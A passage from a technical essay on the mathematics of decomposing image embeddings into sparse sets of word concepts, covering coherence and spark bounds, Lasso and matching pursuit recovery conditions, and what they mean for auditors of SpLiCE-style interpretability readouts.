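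The theorem doesn't guarantee a single answer in practice, because spark measures only exact linear dependence. If holiday had a third coordinate of 0.001 instead of 0, then woman, beach and holiday would be linearly independent, but the two rival codes for z would still produce vectors within a thousandth of each other. A real embedding is also very unlikely to be an exact sum of 256 or fewer atoms, so the theorem would seldom apply.

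Spark is also hard to compute. A guarantee for ten concepts requires a spark of at least 21, so an auditor would have to show that no 20 atoms are dependent. There are about 10⁶⁵ ways to choose 20 atoms from 15,000, too many to check one by one. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always works.

### A bound that an auditor can compute

Coherence is far easier to compute. A dictionary of 15,000 atoms has about 112 million pairs, and a computer can go through their cosine similarities quickly. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that the coherence μ is enough for a guarantee. An exact code with k concepts is the sparsest one, with no equally sparse rival, if

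k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

Gribonval and Nielsen proved a related bound for dictionaries that combine several orthogonal bases, each a set of d atoms at right angles to each other.

The formula follows from the spark theorem once we know that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. To see this, suppose that s atoms are dependent, with weights c₁, …, cₛ, and number them so that c₁ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with a₁ gives

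c₁ + c₂⟨a₂, a₁⟩ + … + cₛ⟨aₛ, a₁⟩ = 0

Each inner product has absolute value at most μ and each weight at most |c₁|, so the terms after the first add up to at most (s − 1)μ|c₁| in absolute value. They have to cancel c₁, which requires (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, or s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Atoms that barely overlap can therefore cancel each other only in large groups.

At SpLiCE's pruning limit of μ = 0.9, the formula gives 1.06, so it guarantees a single answer only for codes with one concept. This guarantee adds almost nothing, since a one-concept code has no one-concept rival in any dictionary without parallel atoms. A guarantee for two concepts requires μ below 1/3, for ten below 1/19 (about 0.053), and for thirty below 1/59 (about 0.017). A single pair of atoms above the limit removes the guarantee for the whole dictionary, and a vocabulary with both "kitchen" and "small kitchen" is unlikely to keep every pair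 below 1/3.

A decomposition can fail this test and still be unique. The original three atoms, woman, beach and swimwear, have a coherence of 0.68, so the formula guarantees uniqueness only for codes that use a single concept. But the three atoms are linearly independent, so every exact code built from them is unique.

### The limit for an ideal dictionary

Choosing the words more carefully would lower the coherence, but only to a point, because there is limited room for 15,000 directions in 512 dimensions. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that m atoms in d dimensions could have:

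μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The lower bound on μ comes from adding up the squares of all the inner products between atoms, including each atom with itself. The m × m table of inner products has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to m, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. The m diagonal entries are all 1, and each of the other m(m − 1) entries is at most μ in absolute value, so m + m(m − 1)μ² ≥ m²/d. Solving for μ gives the bound.

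For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, μ must be at least 0.0434, so the coherence formula can guarantee a unique decomposition only up to 12 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 concepts per image, citing research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. For most of the recommended range, the coherence bound can't guarantee uniqueness with any dictionary of this size.

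Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, applied the same reasoning to the embeddings of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They found that the guaranteed number of concepts grows with √d, so doubling it takes four times the dimensions. At the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, an ideal large dictionary would guarantee about 24 concepts. Guaranteeing 30 with 15,000 atoms would take at least 2,800 dimensions, with the atoms spread almost perfectly evenly. Learned dictionaries can be far from this ideal. Valentin and colleagues found that KSVD, a classic algorithm that alternates between finding codes and adjusting atoms, produces highly coherent dictionaries unless modified.

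Some dictionaries have a structure that allows a better bound. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) notes that any computable lower bound on the spark gives a usable test, and it lists sharper bounds for dictionaries made by joining orthogonal bases. With two such bases the condition becomes k < 1/μ, almost double the general limit. Word vectors don't form orthogonal sets of 512, so these sharper bounds don't apply to a dictionary of words. Even if they did, it would take about 30 bases to hold 15,000 atoms, and the advantage disappears as the number of bases grows.

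### Coherence after centring

SpLiCE prunes its atoms before centring them, but we can estimate how centring changes the similarity of a typical pair. Let r be the squared length of the average concept embedding. If two atoms have a similarity of p and each overlaps with the average as much as a typical atom does, their similarity after centring is (p − r)/(1 − r). The fall from 0.72 to 0.14 for pairs of opposites implies an r of about 0.67. A pair at the pruning limit of 0.9 would then fall to about 0.69. This is a clear improvement, but the guarantee would still cover only decompositions that use a single concept. Even if no pair in the dictionary exceeded 0.14, the average for opposites, it would cover only those with up to four.

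Centring can also raise the coherence. In a dictionary of just woman (1, 0, 0), beach (0, 1, 0) and holiday (0.6, 0.8, 0), the largest similarity is 0.8, between beach and holiday. The average of the three is (0.533, 0.6, 0). Woman and beach start at right angles, but after we subtract the average and rescale, their similarity is −0.96. Coherence uses absolute values, so it rises from 0.8 to 0.96. A shift this large is unlikely with 15,000 atoms.

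### Why the bound is pessimistic

The coherence formula allows for the worst case, in which all the atoms in two rival codes overlap as much as the most similar pair in the dictionary, with signs and weights that make the overlaps add up. If "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.9, the formula can't guarantee a single answer even for codes about beaches.

Tropp's *Greed is Good* introduced a less conservative measure, the cumulative coherence. For a given number n, it is the largest total overlap that any atom has with n others. The earlier proof still works with this total in place of (s − 1)μ, and it shows that codes with k concepts are unique if no atom's 2k − 1 largest overlaps add up to 1 or more. Suppose that every atom has one near-synonym at 0.6 and overlaps of at most 0.05 with everything else. Ordinary coherence then guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one concept, while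 cumulative coherence guarantees it for up to four, because 0.6 plus six overlaps of 0.05 is 0.9. The measure can be computed from similarities the auditor already has, so auditors have little reason not to use it. It helps much less when a word has dozens of close relatives, as "kitchen" does in SpLiCE's vocabulary.

Another way to relax the bound is to ignore the worst pairs of atoms. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* for dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had learned from language and image models. They write the coherence condition as μ < 1/(2K − 1), where K is the largest number of atoms in any code. Their "stability" score is the largest q for which the condition holds when μ has to cover only a share q of the pairs and K only a share q of the inputs. They measure overlap with their own inner product, which is legitimate because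 an invertible linear change of the space does not change the spark.

Their best type of autoencoder scored 99.78% on average across six layers of Gemma-2-2B. This falls short of a guarantee because its dictionary had about 221,000 atoms, so the remaining 0.22% of pairs is some 54 million, or nearly 500 partners for each atom. Any of these pairs could produce a rival code. The score also depends heavily on the length of the codes. A type of autoencoder that always uses 50 atoms per code scored 39%, and by a rough calculation, random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score 37% with codes of that length.

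The stability score still seems useful. Across 40 combinations of model, data and autoencoder, Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between stability and how often the inputs that activate an atom share a meaning. An auditor could reasonably use the score to compare dictionaries, but it cannot rule out alternatives to a particular readout.

### The restricted isometry property

Coherence looks at atoms two at a time, while a readout combines many. The restricted isometry property describes whole groups. A dictionary has this property at order K if there is a constant δ_K below 1 such that every code w with at most K non-zero weights satisfies

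(1 − δ_K)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Cw‖² ≤ (1 + δ_K)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The property means that turning a sparse code into an embedding roughly preserves the code's length, so no combination of a few atoms nearly cancels out.

Uniqueness for k concepts requires the property at order 2k. If two codes with k concepts each gave the same embedding, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero weights and would produce the zero vector. The left-hand inequality then forces the difference to be zero, so the two codes are the same. The property at order k is not enough, because the difference between two such codes can have more than k non-zero weights.

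The constant also measures how robust the answer is to noise. If δ at order 2k is small, two very different readouts must produce clearly different embeddings. Spark doesn't measure this, because it doesn't distinguish a set of vectors that nearly cancel from any other independent set.

Confirming the property is NP-hard, as Hu and colleagues point out. For ten concepts, an auditor would have to examine every group of 20 atoms, the same 10⁶⁵ groups as before. Coherence gives a shortcut, since δ_K is at most (K − 1)μ. But setting K = 2k and requiring this bound to be below 1 gives k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 again, so the shortcut doesn't improve on the earlier uniqueness condition.

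Testing a sample of groups can reveal problems but not rule them out, because the worst group tested gives only a lower limit on δ. A single pair is often enough to show that δ is large, because δ₂ equals the coherence and δ cannot fall as the order rises. If "kitchen" and "small kitchen" have a similarity of 0.69, then δ is at least 0.69 at every order from 2 upwards. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" and hope that someone will study restricted isometry in transformer embeddings.

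### What happens in the typical case

Random dictionaries do much better than the worst-case bounds suggest. Donoho and Tanner worked out how many concepts a code can have before the standard convex method, which picks the exact code with the smallest total weight, stops finding it. The change is abrupt in high dimensions. Below a threshold the method recovers nearly every code, and above it the method nearly always fails. When the dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions, the threshold is roughly

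k ≈ d / (2 ln(m/d))

For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, this is about 75 concepts, well above the 10 to 30 that SpLiCE uses. The results for this size of dictionary compare as follows:

| Dictionary | Basis of the result | Codes covered | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of 0.9 | Coherence | All | 1 |
| Random directions (coherence about 0.25) | Coherence | All | 2 |
| No pair above 0.14 | Coherence | All | 4 |
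| Lowest possible coherence (0.043) | Coherence and Welch bound | All | 12 |
| Random directions | Typical-case threshold | Nearly all | about 75 |
| Random directions | Spark | All | 256 |

The three limits for random directions are 2, 75 and 256. The limit of 2 comes from a coherence of 0.25, which is a rough estimate of the largest overlap among 112 million random pairs. The limit of 75 is lower than the spark limit of 256 because it concerns whether a practical method finds the code, while spark concerns only whether the code is unique. The gap between 2 and 75 shows that we can infer little about ordinary codes from a failed coherence test.

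The threshold assumes that the atoms point in random directions and that the concepts in a code are unrelated to one another. Word dictionaries break both assumptions, so the threshold doesn't show that SpLiCE's readouts are safe.

The atoms cluster by meaning, so overlaps are large between the similar words that a readout has to choose between. The atoms may also vary mainly along a few directions of the space, which would lower the effective number of dimensions. If all 15,000 atoms lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the same formula would give about 10 concepts instead of 75.

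The concepts in a picture also cluster. Suppose that 110 of the 15,000 atoms are kitchen phrases. Ten concepts drawn at random would include two or more of these about once in 400 draws, so a result about nearly all codes can hold even if every code with two kitchen phrases fails. Pictures of kitchens normally have such codes. A woman in swimwear on a beach is a similar combination, and auditors look for this kind of association.

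### An experiment with known atoms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) compared the coherence limit with actual recovery. They built 1,000-point signals by placing copies of ten single-frequency waves, each 99 points long, at random positions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder that can use the same atom at different positions, and checked how closely its atoms matched the true waves.

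In this setting, the coherence bound limits the number of copies active within a stretch as long as one wave. The limit is about 2.1 for different waves, which had a coherence of 0.31, and about 1.01 for shifted copies of the same wave, which had a coherence of 0.98.

Recovery fell as the signals became more crowded. With an average of up to one active copy per stretch, the learned atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones. The similarity was 0.75 at 1.2 copies, 0.82 at 1.4, 0.57 at 2.4 and 0.56 at 4.8. It was 0.33 before training, so training improved the atoms even in the most crowded signals.

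This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than it first appears. The experiment measured whether the autoencoder learned the right dictionary, which is harder than finding a code when the dictionary is known. The theorem limits the largest number of copies in any stretch, while the experiment varied the average. Results also differed a lot between the five seeds, and no settings between 1.4 and 2.4 were tested, so the data cannot show that recovery fails at the predicted point.

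The theorem doesn't predict failure beyond the limit, where a code may still be unique. The bound probably works well for shifted waves because the worst case is common. Two shifted waves of the same frequency add up to another wave of that frequency wherever they overlap, so a crowded signal has several near-equivalent descriptions. Word dictionaries may behave more like these waves than like random directions when describing a picture takes several related words.

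### Why nonnegative weights are not enough

SpLiCE also forbids negative weights, which can make a code unique even without sparsity. For example, if the atoms are woman, beach and holiday before centring, and the embedding is woman itself, (1, 0, 0), the only nonnegative code is woman alone. Including holiday would add some of the beach direction, which only a negative weight on beach could remove. This works because the three atoms all point to the same side of the space, so positive amounts of them cannot cancel out.

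Centring destroys this protection. Let gᵢ be the embedding of concept i and ḡ the average over the dictionary. Before rescaling, each centred vector is gᵢ − ḡ, with some length ℓᵢ, and the atom is aᵢ = (gᵢ − ḡ)/ℓᵢ. If we give each atom a weight equal to its length before rescaling, we get

ℓ₁a₁ + … + ℓₘaₘ = (g₁ + … + gₘ) − mḡ = 0

These weights are all positive as long as no concept is exactly equal to the average. Adding any positive multiple of them to a nonnegative code therefore gives another nonnegative code for exactly the same embedding. For the three centred atoms, 0.760 of woman plus 0.667 of beach plus 0.211 of holiday is zero, so the centred woman atom has infinitely many nonnegative codes. One of them is 1.760 of woman, 0.667 of beach and 0.211 of holiday.

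By the same equation, a positive combination of the other atoms can replace a negative weight on any one atom. For example, moving the "tiger" term to the other side shows that "minus tiger" is a positive combination of the remaining 14,999 concepts. If the centred atoms span the space, nonnegative weights can therefore reproduce any vector exactly, including pure noise. Banning negative weights may still make readouts easier to understand.

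The argument relies on subtracting the dictionary's own average, as SpLiCE does. With an average from some other list of words, the sum would not cancel exactly, although a large vocabulary spread around its centre would probably contain other positive combinations that do. The codes built this way use every atom in the dictionary, so a sparsity requirement would reject them. Nonnegativity can still rule out particular short rivals that need a negative weight. None of the bounds above reflects this, so an auditor who wanted to rely on it would have to search for the rivals that remain.

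## How the solver and the penalty choose among explanations

Theory seldom guarantees that an embedding has only one code in a dictionary of words, so the code an auditor sees depends partly on the solver. No solver can try every set of ten concepts out of 15,000, so the two standard methods avoid that search. The Lasso penalizes the total weight in a code instead of the number of concepts, which makes the problem much easier, and orthogonal matching pursuit adds one concept at a time. Both can report a concept that is not in the embedding, even when the embedding is an exact sum of two concept vectors.

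### The two solvers

The Lasso finds the weights that minimise

½‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is half the squared length of the residual. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the sum of the weights when none can be negative. Each unit of absolute weight therefore adds λ to the objective. Raising λ shrinks the weights and sets more of them to exactly zero. The objective is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, and standard software handles thousands of atoms.

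Bhalla and colleagues use a nonnegative Lasso for SpLiCE. They choose λ to get 5 to 20 concepts per image, which means about 0.2 to 0.3 on most of their datasets. Their objective is exactly twice the one above, so their λ has the same meaning. Some papers drop the ½ without doubling the penalty, so λ must be twice as large to give the same sparse code, and an auditor should therefore record the formula along with λ.

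With nonnegative weights, a code is a Lasso solution if and only if every atom in it has an inner product of exactly λ with the residual and every other atom has an inner product of at most λ.

Orthogonal matching pursuit has no penalty. It works as follows:

1. Set the residual equal to the embedding z.
2. Add the atom with the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Refit the weights of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares.
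4. Recompute the residual and go back to step 2, stopping when there are enough concepts or the residual is small.

The nonnegative version requires the refitted weights to be zero or more. In the ordinary version, refitting leaves the residual at right angles to every chosen atom, so the method never chooses the same atom twice.

In the example with woman, beach and swimwear, where z = (0.707, 0.707, 0), matching pursuit picks swimwear first because it is the atom most similar to z. Woman and beach tie in the second step, and adding either one raises the reconstruction's cosine similarity to z only from 0.962 to 0.964. The third step adds the other, and the refit then gives 0.707 of woman, 0.707 of beach and none of swimwear. The refit removes swimwear only after every atom in the dictionary has been selected, so an auditor who stops at 20 concepts out of 15,000 can't rely on this correction.

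### Why the Lasso's answer is unique

The Lasso nearly always has a single solution. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) reviews a proof that the solution is unique when the atoms are in general position. Roughly, this means that no three atoms lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space, even after reversing the direction of some of them. Atoms drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1, however many there are. Word vectors probably satisfy it too, unless the vocabulary contains duplicates.

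All codes that minimise the objective give the same reconstruction, and so the same residual, because the average of two minimisers with different reconstructions would have a lower objective than either. Only atoms whose inner product with that residual is λ in absolute value can have non-zero weights. General position makes those atoms linearly independent, so only one set of weights on them can produce the reconstruction.

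This argument holds for any z, however it arose, so it cannot show that the solution contains the right concepts. For example, the earlier dictionary of woman, beach and holiday is in general position, so z has only one Lasso solution even though it has infinitely many exact codes. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the exact code with the smallest total weight. Woman plus beach has a total weight of 1.41, while 0.177 of woman plus 0.884 of holiday has a total of 1.06, so the Lasso selects woman and holiday. If the network formed the embedding by adding woman and beach, this unique solution wrongly includes holiday in place of beach.

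*The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ali and Tibshirani, 2018) extends the uniqueness result, under weak conditions, to penalties on combinations of weights, such as the differences between them. An analyst who switched to one of these penalties could get a different list of concepts and again correctly describe it as the only solution.

When the atoms are not in general position, the solution can also depend on the solver. Tibshirani ran two algorithms on one problem with ten atoms in five dimensions. One solution gave the fourth atom a weight of 0.497 and the other gave it zero, although both were exact minima of the same objective. Linear programming can find the lowest and highest weight each atom takes across all solutions. This shows an auditor which concepts appear in every solution. These ranges cover only solutions that tie on the Lasso objective, so in the holiday example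 they would not reveal the code with woman and beach.

### When an outside atom is too cheap

The three-atom example shows why the Lasso gives weight to swimwear. One unit of swimwear can replace 0.68 of woman and 0.68 of beach. This swap lowers the total weight by 0.36, and the only new error is in the third coordinate, where swimwear has 0.274. Swapping in t units lowers the penalty by 0.36λt and adds ½ × 0.075t² to the squared-error term. For any positive λ, the reduction is larger than the added error when t is small enough. The sum of the two terms is lowest at t = 0.36λ/0.075, or about 4.8λ.

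Tropp's exact recovery condition rules out such bargains. Let S be the true support, and approximate each outside atom a as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the atoms in S. If C_S⁺a is the list of weights in that sum, the condition is

‖C_S⁺a‖₁ < 1 for every atom a outside S

For swimwear the weights are 0.68 and 0.68, so the value is 1.36 and the condition fails.

When the condition holds and the embedding is an exact sum of the atoms in S, matching pursuit finds S. The residual starts as a combination of atoms in S, so an outside atom's inner product with it is a weighted sum of those atoms' inner products with it. If the absolute weights add up to less than 1, that sum is smaller than the largest inner product in S, and the method picks an atom in S. The new residual is also a combination of atoms in S, so the same argument applies at each step until the method has found them all.

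The exact recovery condition also guarantees recovery by basis pursuit, the convex method that picks the exact code with the smallest total weight. Replacing the outside atoms in a rival code with true atoms always lowers its total weight, because the true atoms need less weight to produce the same result. The coherence bound implies the condition for every support of the size it covers. But a particular support can satisfy the condition even in a dictionary that fails the bound, for instance when the most similar words are unrelated to the picture.

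The condition is close to the best possible for matching pursuit. Tropp proved that if the condition fails for a support, but codes of that size are unique, matching pursuit will get some mixture of those atoms wrong. With woman and beach, matching pursuit fails when the smaller weight is more than about 0.47 of the larger. In z = 0.958 woman + 0.287 beach, the ratio is about 0.30, and matching pursuit correctly picks woman first and then beach.

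The Lasso gets even this easier mixture wrong. At λ = 0.2 it assigns weights of 0.59 to woman and 0.24 to swimwear, and no positive λ makes it select only woman and beach. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (2011) explains the difference for basis pursuit, the exact-fit version of the Lasso. Basis pursuit's success depends on the signs of the true weights but not their sizes, while matching pursuit's success also depends on the sizes.

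*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives a condition that depends on the signs of the true weights. This irrepresentable condition multiplies each weight in C_S⁺a by the sign of the corresponding true weight and requires the absolute value of the sum to be below 1. The paper proves that, with a fixed set of variables and a growing amount of data, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to select the right variables. This result does not carry over directly to embeddings, which have a fixed number of coordinates, but the Lasso can fail on them for the same reason.

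One of their simulations is nearly the three-atom example. They built a third variable from ⅔ of the first, ⅔ of the second and ⅓ of independent noise, which gives a value of 4/3. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the Lasso selected the irrelevant third variable first and never dropped it. When the weights were −2 and 3, the two contributions cancelled, and a suitable λ selected the right variables.

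In a nonnegative readout all the true signs are positive, so when an outside atom is written as a combination of the active atoms, its weights need only sum to less than 1. In the holiday dictionary, for example, beach equals 1.25 of holiday minus 0.75 of woman. The absolute weights sum to 2, which fails the exact recovery condition, but the plain sum is 0.5, so the Lasso can return woman and holiday. It cannot return woman and beach, because holiday equals 0.6 of woman plus 0.8 of beach, and those weights sum to 1.4.

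The irrepresentable condition is hard to meet when many concepts are present. Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes and counted how many met it. All of them did when there were 8 variables and one was relevant. With 256 variables, 19.5% met it when 32 were relevant, and none did when 64 were. These random matrices are not word dictionaries, so the percentages are weak evidence about SpLiCE, but they do suggest that auditors should not assume the condition holds.

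An auditor also can't test the condition on the true support without already knowing that support, and testing the reported support can mislead. If the readout is swimwear alone, the best approximation of either woman or beach has a coefficient of 0.68 on swimwear, which is below the limit of 1, so the condition holds. Any readout with a single concept passes, because no other atom can have a cosine similarity of 1 with it. The correct support, woman and beach, fails, with a value of 1.36.

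Even a theorem that allows for residuals can support the wrong readout here. Tropp (2006), in *Just Relax*, studied the same penalised objective and showed that the Lasso's support stays inside a set S if

largest inner product of any atom with the residual of S ≤ λ × (1 − largest ‖C_S⁺a‖₁)

The residual of S is what remains after the best least-squares fit with the atoms in S. If S contains only swimwear, the left side is 0.053 and the bracket is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The theorem therefore guarantees that the Lasso selects no atom except swimwear when λ is at least 0.166. This can hold even if the network added together different atoms, because the theorem only compares the Lasso with the best fit on a chosen set of atoms.

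### Following the readout as λ changes

Solving the three-atom problem for each λ gives these weights:

| λ | Woman | Beach | Swimwear | Cosine similarity with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.998 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.989 |
| 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.970 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.962 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.962 |

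All three concepts appear when λ is between 0 and 0.166. Only swimwear appears between 0.166 and 0.962, and above 0.962 the code is empty. At λ = 0.1 the reconstruction is nearly perfect, but the embedding does not contain the strongest concept. SpLiCE typically uses a λ of 0.2 to 0.3, which in this example would give only swimwear.

An auditor who sees only one row of this table cannot tell how much the list of concepts depends on λ. Running the solver over a range of values takes little compute and shows where each concept enters and leaves the list. Swimwear persists over the widest range, appearing at every λ that gives a non-empty code, so persistence alone does not make a concept trustworthy.

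The direction of change is more informative. As the penalty λ falls below 0.166, the weight of "swimwear" falls towards zero while the weights of "woman" and "beach" grow. A concept that loses weight as the penalty falls is probably substituting for others. But a real concept can also lose weight to a close synonym that enters at a lower λ, so the loss is a reason to investigate, not proof.

The correct answer appears at the small-λ end of the path only because the example is exactly sparse. For almost any real embedding, as Tropp points out, the solution stops being sparse when λ is very small. In 512 dimensions it generally has 512 non-zero weights, so an auditor cannot find the true concepts by lowering λ until the list stops changing.

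### How close the other concepts came

The test for a Lasso solution also measures how close an excluded concept came to entering the list. At a solution, the concept's inner product with the residual, divided by λ, is at most 1. A value near 1 means that a slightly different λ or embedding could add the concept, and a value clearly above 1 means that the solver stopped too early.

At λ = 0.2, the readout is swimwear alone, and woman and beach both score 0.95. An auditor who reported these scores with the list would see that two other concepts were nearly in it. At λ = 0.5, they still score 0.79. The irrepresentable condition applies the same calculation to the true support. If we force the Lasso to use only woman and beach, the residual has an inner product of λ with each, and therefore 1.36λ with swimwear. Swimwear exceeds the entry limit by 36% at every λ that leaves both weights positive.

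A concept with a low score can still belong to a rival explanation. In the holiday dictionary, the Lasso reports woman and holiday for small λ, and beach scores only 0.5, yet woman and beach reproduce the embedding exactly. The score measures the effect of adding one atom to the current code, but reaching this rival also requires removing holiday. An auditor can look for such rivals by deleting a reported concept from the dictionary and solving again. This check is especially important for concepts that would lead to an accusation of bias.

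### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty removes false concepts, but it also lowers the weights of real ones. If the atoms are at right angles, the Lasso subtracts λ from every weight and sets anything below λ to zero. At λ = 0.2, a concept with a true weight of 0.25 is given a weight of 0.05, and one with a true weight of 0.15 disappears. A concept's absence from the readout therefore shows at most that its weight is below λ. The distortion can be much larger when atoms overlap. In the three-atom example, woman and beach each lose about 4.3λ, and swimwear gains 4.8λ.

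Zhao and Yu attribute the false selections to this shrinkage. The Lasso reduces the true weights too much, and a correlated atom from outside the true set enters to compensate. A common remedy is to use the Lasso only to choose the atoms, then drop the penalty and refit their weights by least squares. For any λ below 0.166, the refit recovers the correct weights on the three atoms, which are 0.707 for woman, 0.707 for beach and zero for swimwear. Above 0.166, it only raises the weight of swimwear to 0.96, because refitting cannot restore a concept that the Lasso has removed.

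Zhao and Yu also discuss a more thorough version from Osborne and colleagues, which uses the Lasso to produce a generous shortlist and then searches it for the best small subset. In their simulations, this consistently selected the right model. An auditor could use a small λ to get 40 candidates and then search those, which is far more practical than searching 15,000. The final list would still depend on the rule for choosing its length.

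Matching pursuit refits its weights at every step, so they are not shrunk toward zero, but they depend on which concepts it chose early. It can also fit much worse than the best combination of the same number of concepts. Under a strict limit on the overlaps between concepts, Tropp bounds its error with k concepts at √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error, a factor of 7.8 for ten concepts. A dictionary with near-synonyms exceeds the overlap limit, so the bound does not apply to it.

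### Sharing weight among similar words

When two atoms are nearly the same, the Lasso tends to keep only one. Suppose "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and an embedding has inner products of 0.80 with sofa and 0.76 with couch. At λ = 0.2, the Lasso gives sofa a weight of 0.6 and couch a weight of zero, although couch scores 0.95 on the entry test. If the inner products were swapped, it would keep only couch. The decompositions of two pictures of the same room could therefore have no concept in common.

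The elastic net reduces this problem by adding a charge for squared weights:

½‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁ + (α/2)‖w‖²

With the extra term, splitting a weight between two similar atoms gives a lower objective than putting it all on one. With α = 0.2, the sofa example gives 0.35 of sofa and 0.19 of couch, and reversing the inner products only swaps the two numbers, so both words stay on the list. Gallier and Quaintance (2025) note that the elastic net always has a unique solution. This holds even with duplicate atoms, which get equal weights.

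The drawback of an elastic net is that it gives a longer list of concepts with smaller weights, which a cut-off can hide, as with the kitchen phrases. The equal division between duplicates also comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence that the network uses both words. In the three-atom example, an elastic net with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.1 gives 0.14 of woman, 0.14 of beach and 0.52 of swimwear. This is better than swimwear alone because the auditor sees the two real concepts, but swimwear, the false one, still has the largest weight.

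### Favouring concepts that belong together

COMP, short for Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, is the algorithm that *From Weights to Concepts* uses to name directions in the weights of CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. The first step is ordinary matching pursuit. After that, each candidate's score is

inner product with the residual + κ × average similarity to the concepts already chosen

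The paper's symbol for κ is λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the Lasso. Setting κ to zero gives ordinary nonnegative matching pursuit.

Suppose the method has chosen "beach", which has a similarity of 0.8 with "seaside" and none with "woman". The residual has an inner product of 0.20 with "woman" and 0.10 with "seaside", so ordinary matching pursuit adds "woman". With κ = 0.3, COMP scores "seaside" at 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34 and "woman" at 0.20, so it adds "seaside" even though "woman" explains more of the residual.

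The benefit is a list that people can understand at a glance. One direction's list was "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Another's was "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the number two. In *From Weights to Concepts*, GPT-5-mini rated such lists for coherence, and the researchers measured how well each list reconstructed its direction. Ordinary matching pursuit reconstructed well but often gave disjointed lists. Choosing the concepts most similar to the direction gave coherent lists that reconstructed poorly, and making the lists longer barely improved the reconstruction. COMP's lists were nearly as coherent as the lists of most similar concepts and reconstructed nearly as well as those from matching pursuit.

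The coherence ratings are weak evidence that the names are right, because the scoring rule rewards coherence directly. A better test in the same paper used the names to decide which directions to remove. The researchers removed those that COMP linked to backgrounds or locations, then had CLIP classify birds shown against backgrounds that don't match their habitats. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the group of pictures CLIP classified worst. Removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered both figures. The names were therefore informative about what the directions do, at least as a group, although this does not confirm every listed word.

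A preference for coherence is reasonable for a single direction in a single head, which may well have one theme. It is riskier for the embedding of a whole picture, because pictures often contain unrelated things. An auditor may be looking for an association between women and swimwear, or between a disease and the brand of scanner. COMP makes such pairs harder to find because the concepts do not obviously belong together. An auditor who still uses COMP can rerun it with κ = 0 to see which concepts the preference excluded.

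## How the unexplained part of an embedding widens the range of answers

The recovery guarantees assume that a few concepts reproduce the embedding exactly, but real decompositions leave a residual. If the embedding has length one and the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of c with it, the best rescaling of the reconstruction leaves a residual of length √(1 − c²). A similarity of 0.80 leaves a residual of 0.60. With a residual this large, many other sets of concept weights fit almost as well, so a range of possible weights for each concept is more accurate than a single number.

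### A stability theorem for noisy embeddings

Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, proved a standard result for this case. Suppose that a true code w₀ uses k concepts, and that the embedding z lies within a distance ε of Cw₀. An auditor finds ŵ, the sparsest code whose residual is no longer than δ, where δ is at least ε. If the dictionary has coherence μ and k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, then

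‖ŵ − w₀‖ ≤ (ε + δ) / √(1 − μ(2k − 1))

Cw₀ lies within ε of z and Cŵ lies within δ of z, so they are at most ε + δ apart. The true code w₀ also meets the tolerance, so ŵ uses at most k concepts, and the difference between the two codes involves at most 2k atoms, as in the exact case. With coherence μ, any combination of at most 2k atoms is at least √(1 − μ(2k − 1)) times as long as its vector of weights. Dividing ε + δ by this factor gives the bound.

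If ε and δ are both 0.6, the bound for a single concept at a coherence of 0.9 is 3.8, although the concept's weight is only about 0.8. Even if all the atoms were at right angles, the bound would be 1.2. A readout that listed no concepts would satisfy that bound, because its error would be only about 0.8. For ten concepts in the most evenly spread dictionary possible of 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, a bound of 0.1 would require a residual of about 0.02, which means a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the embedding and its reconstruction.

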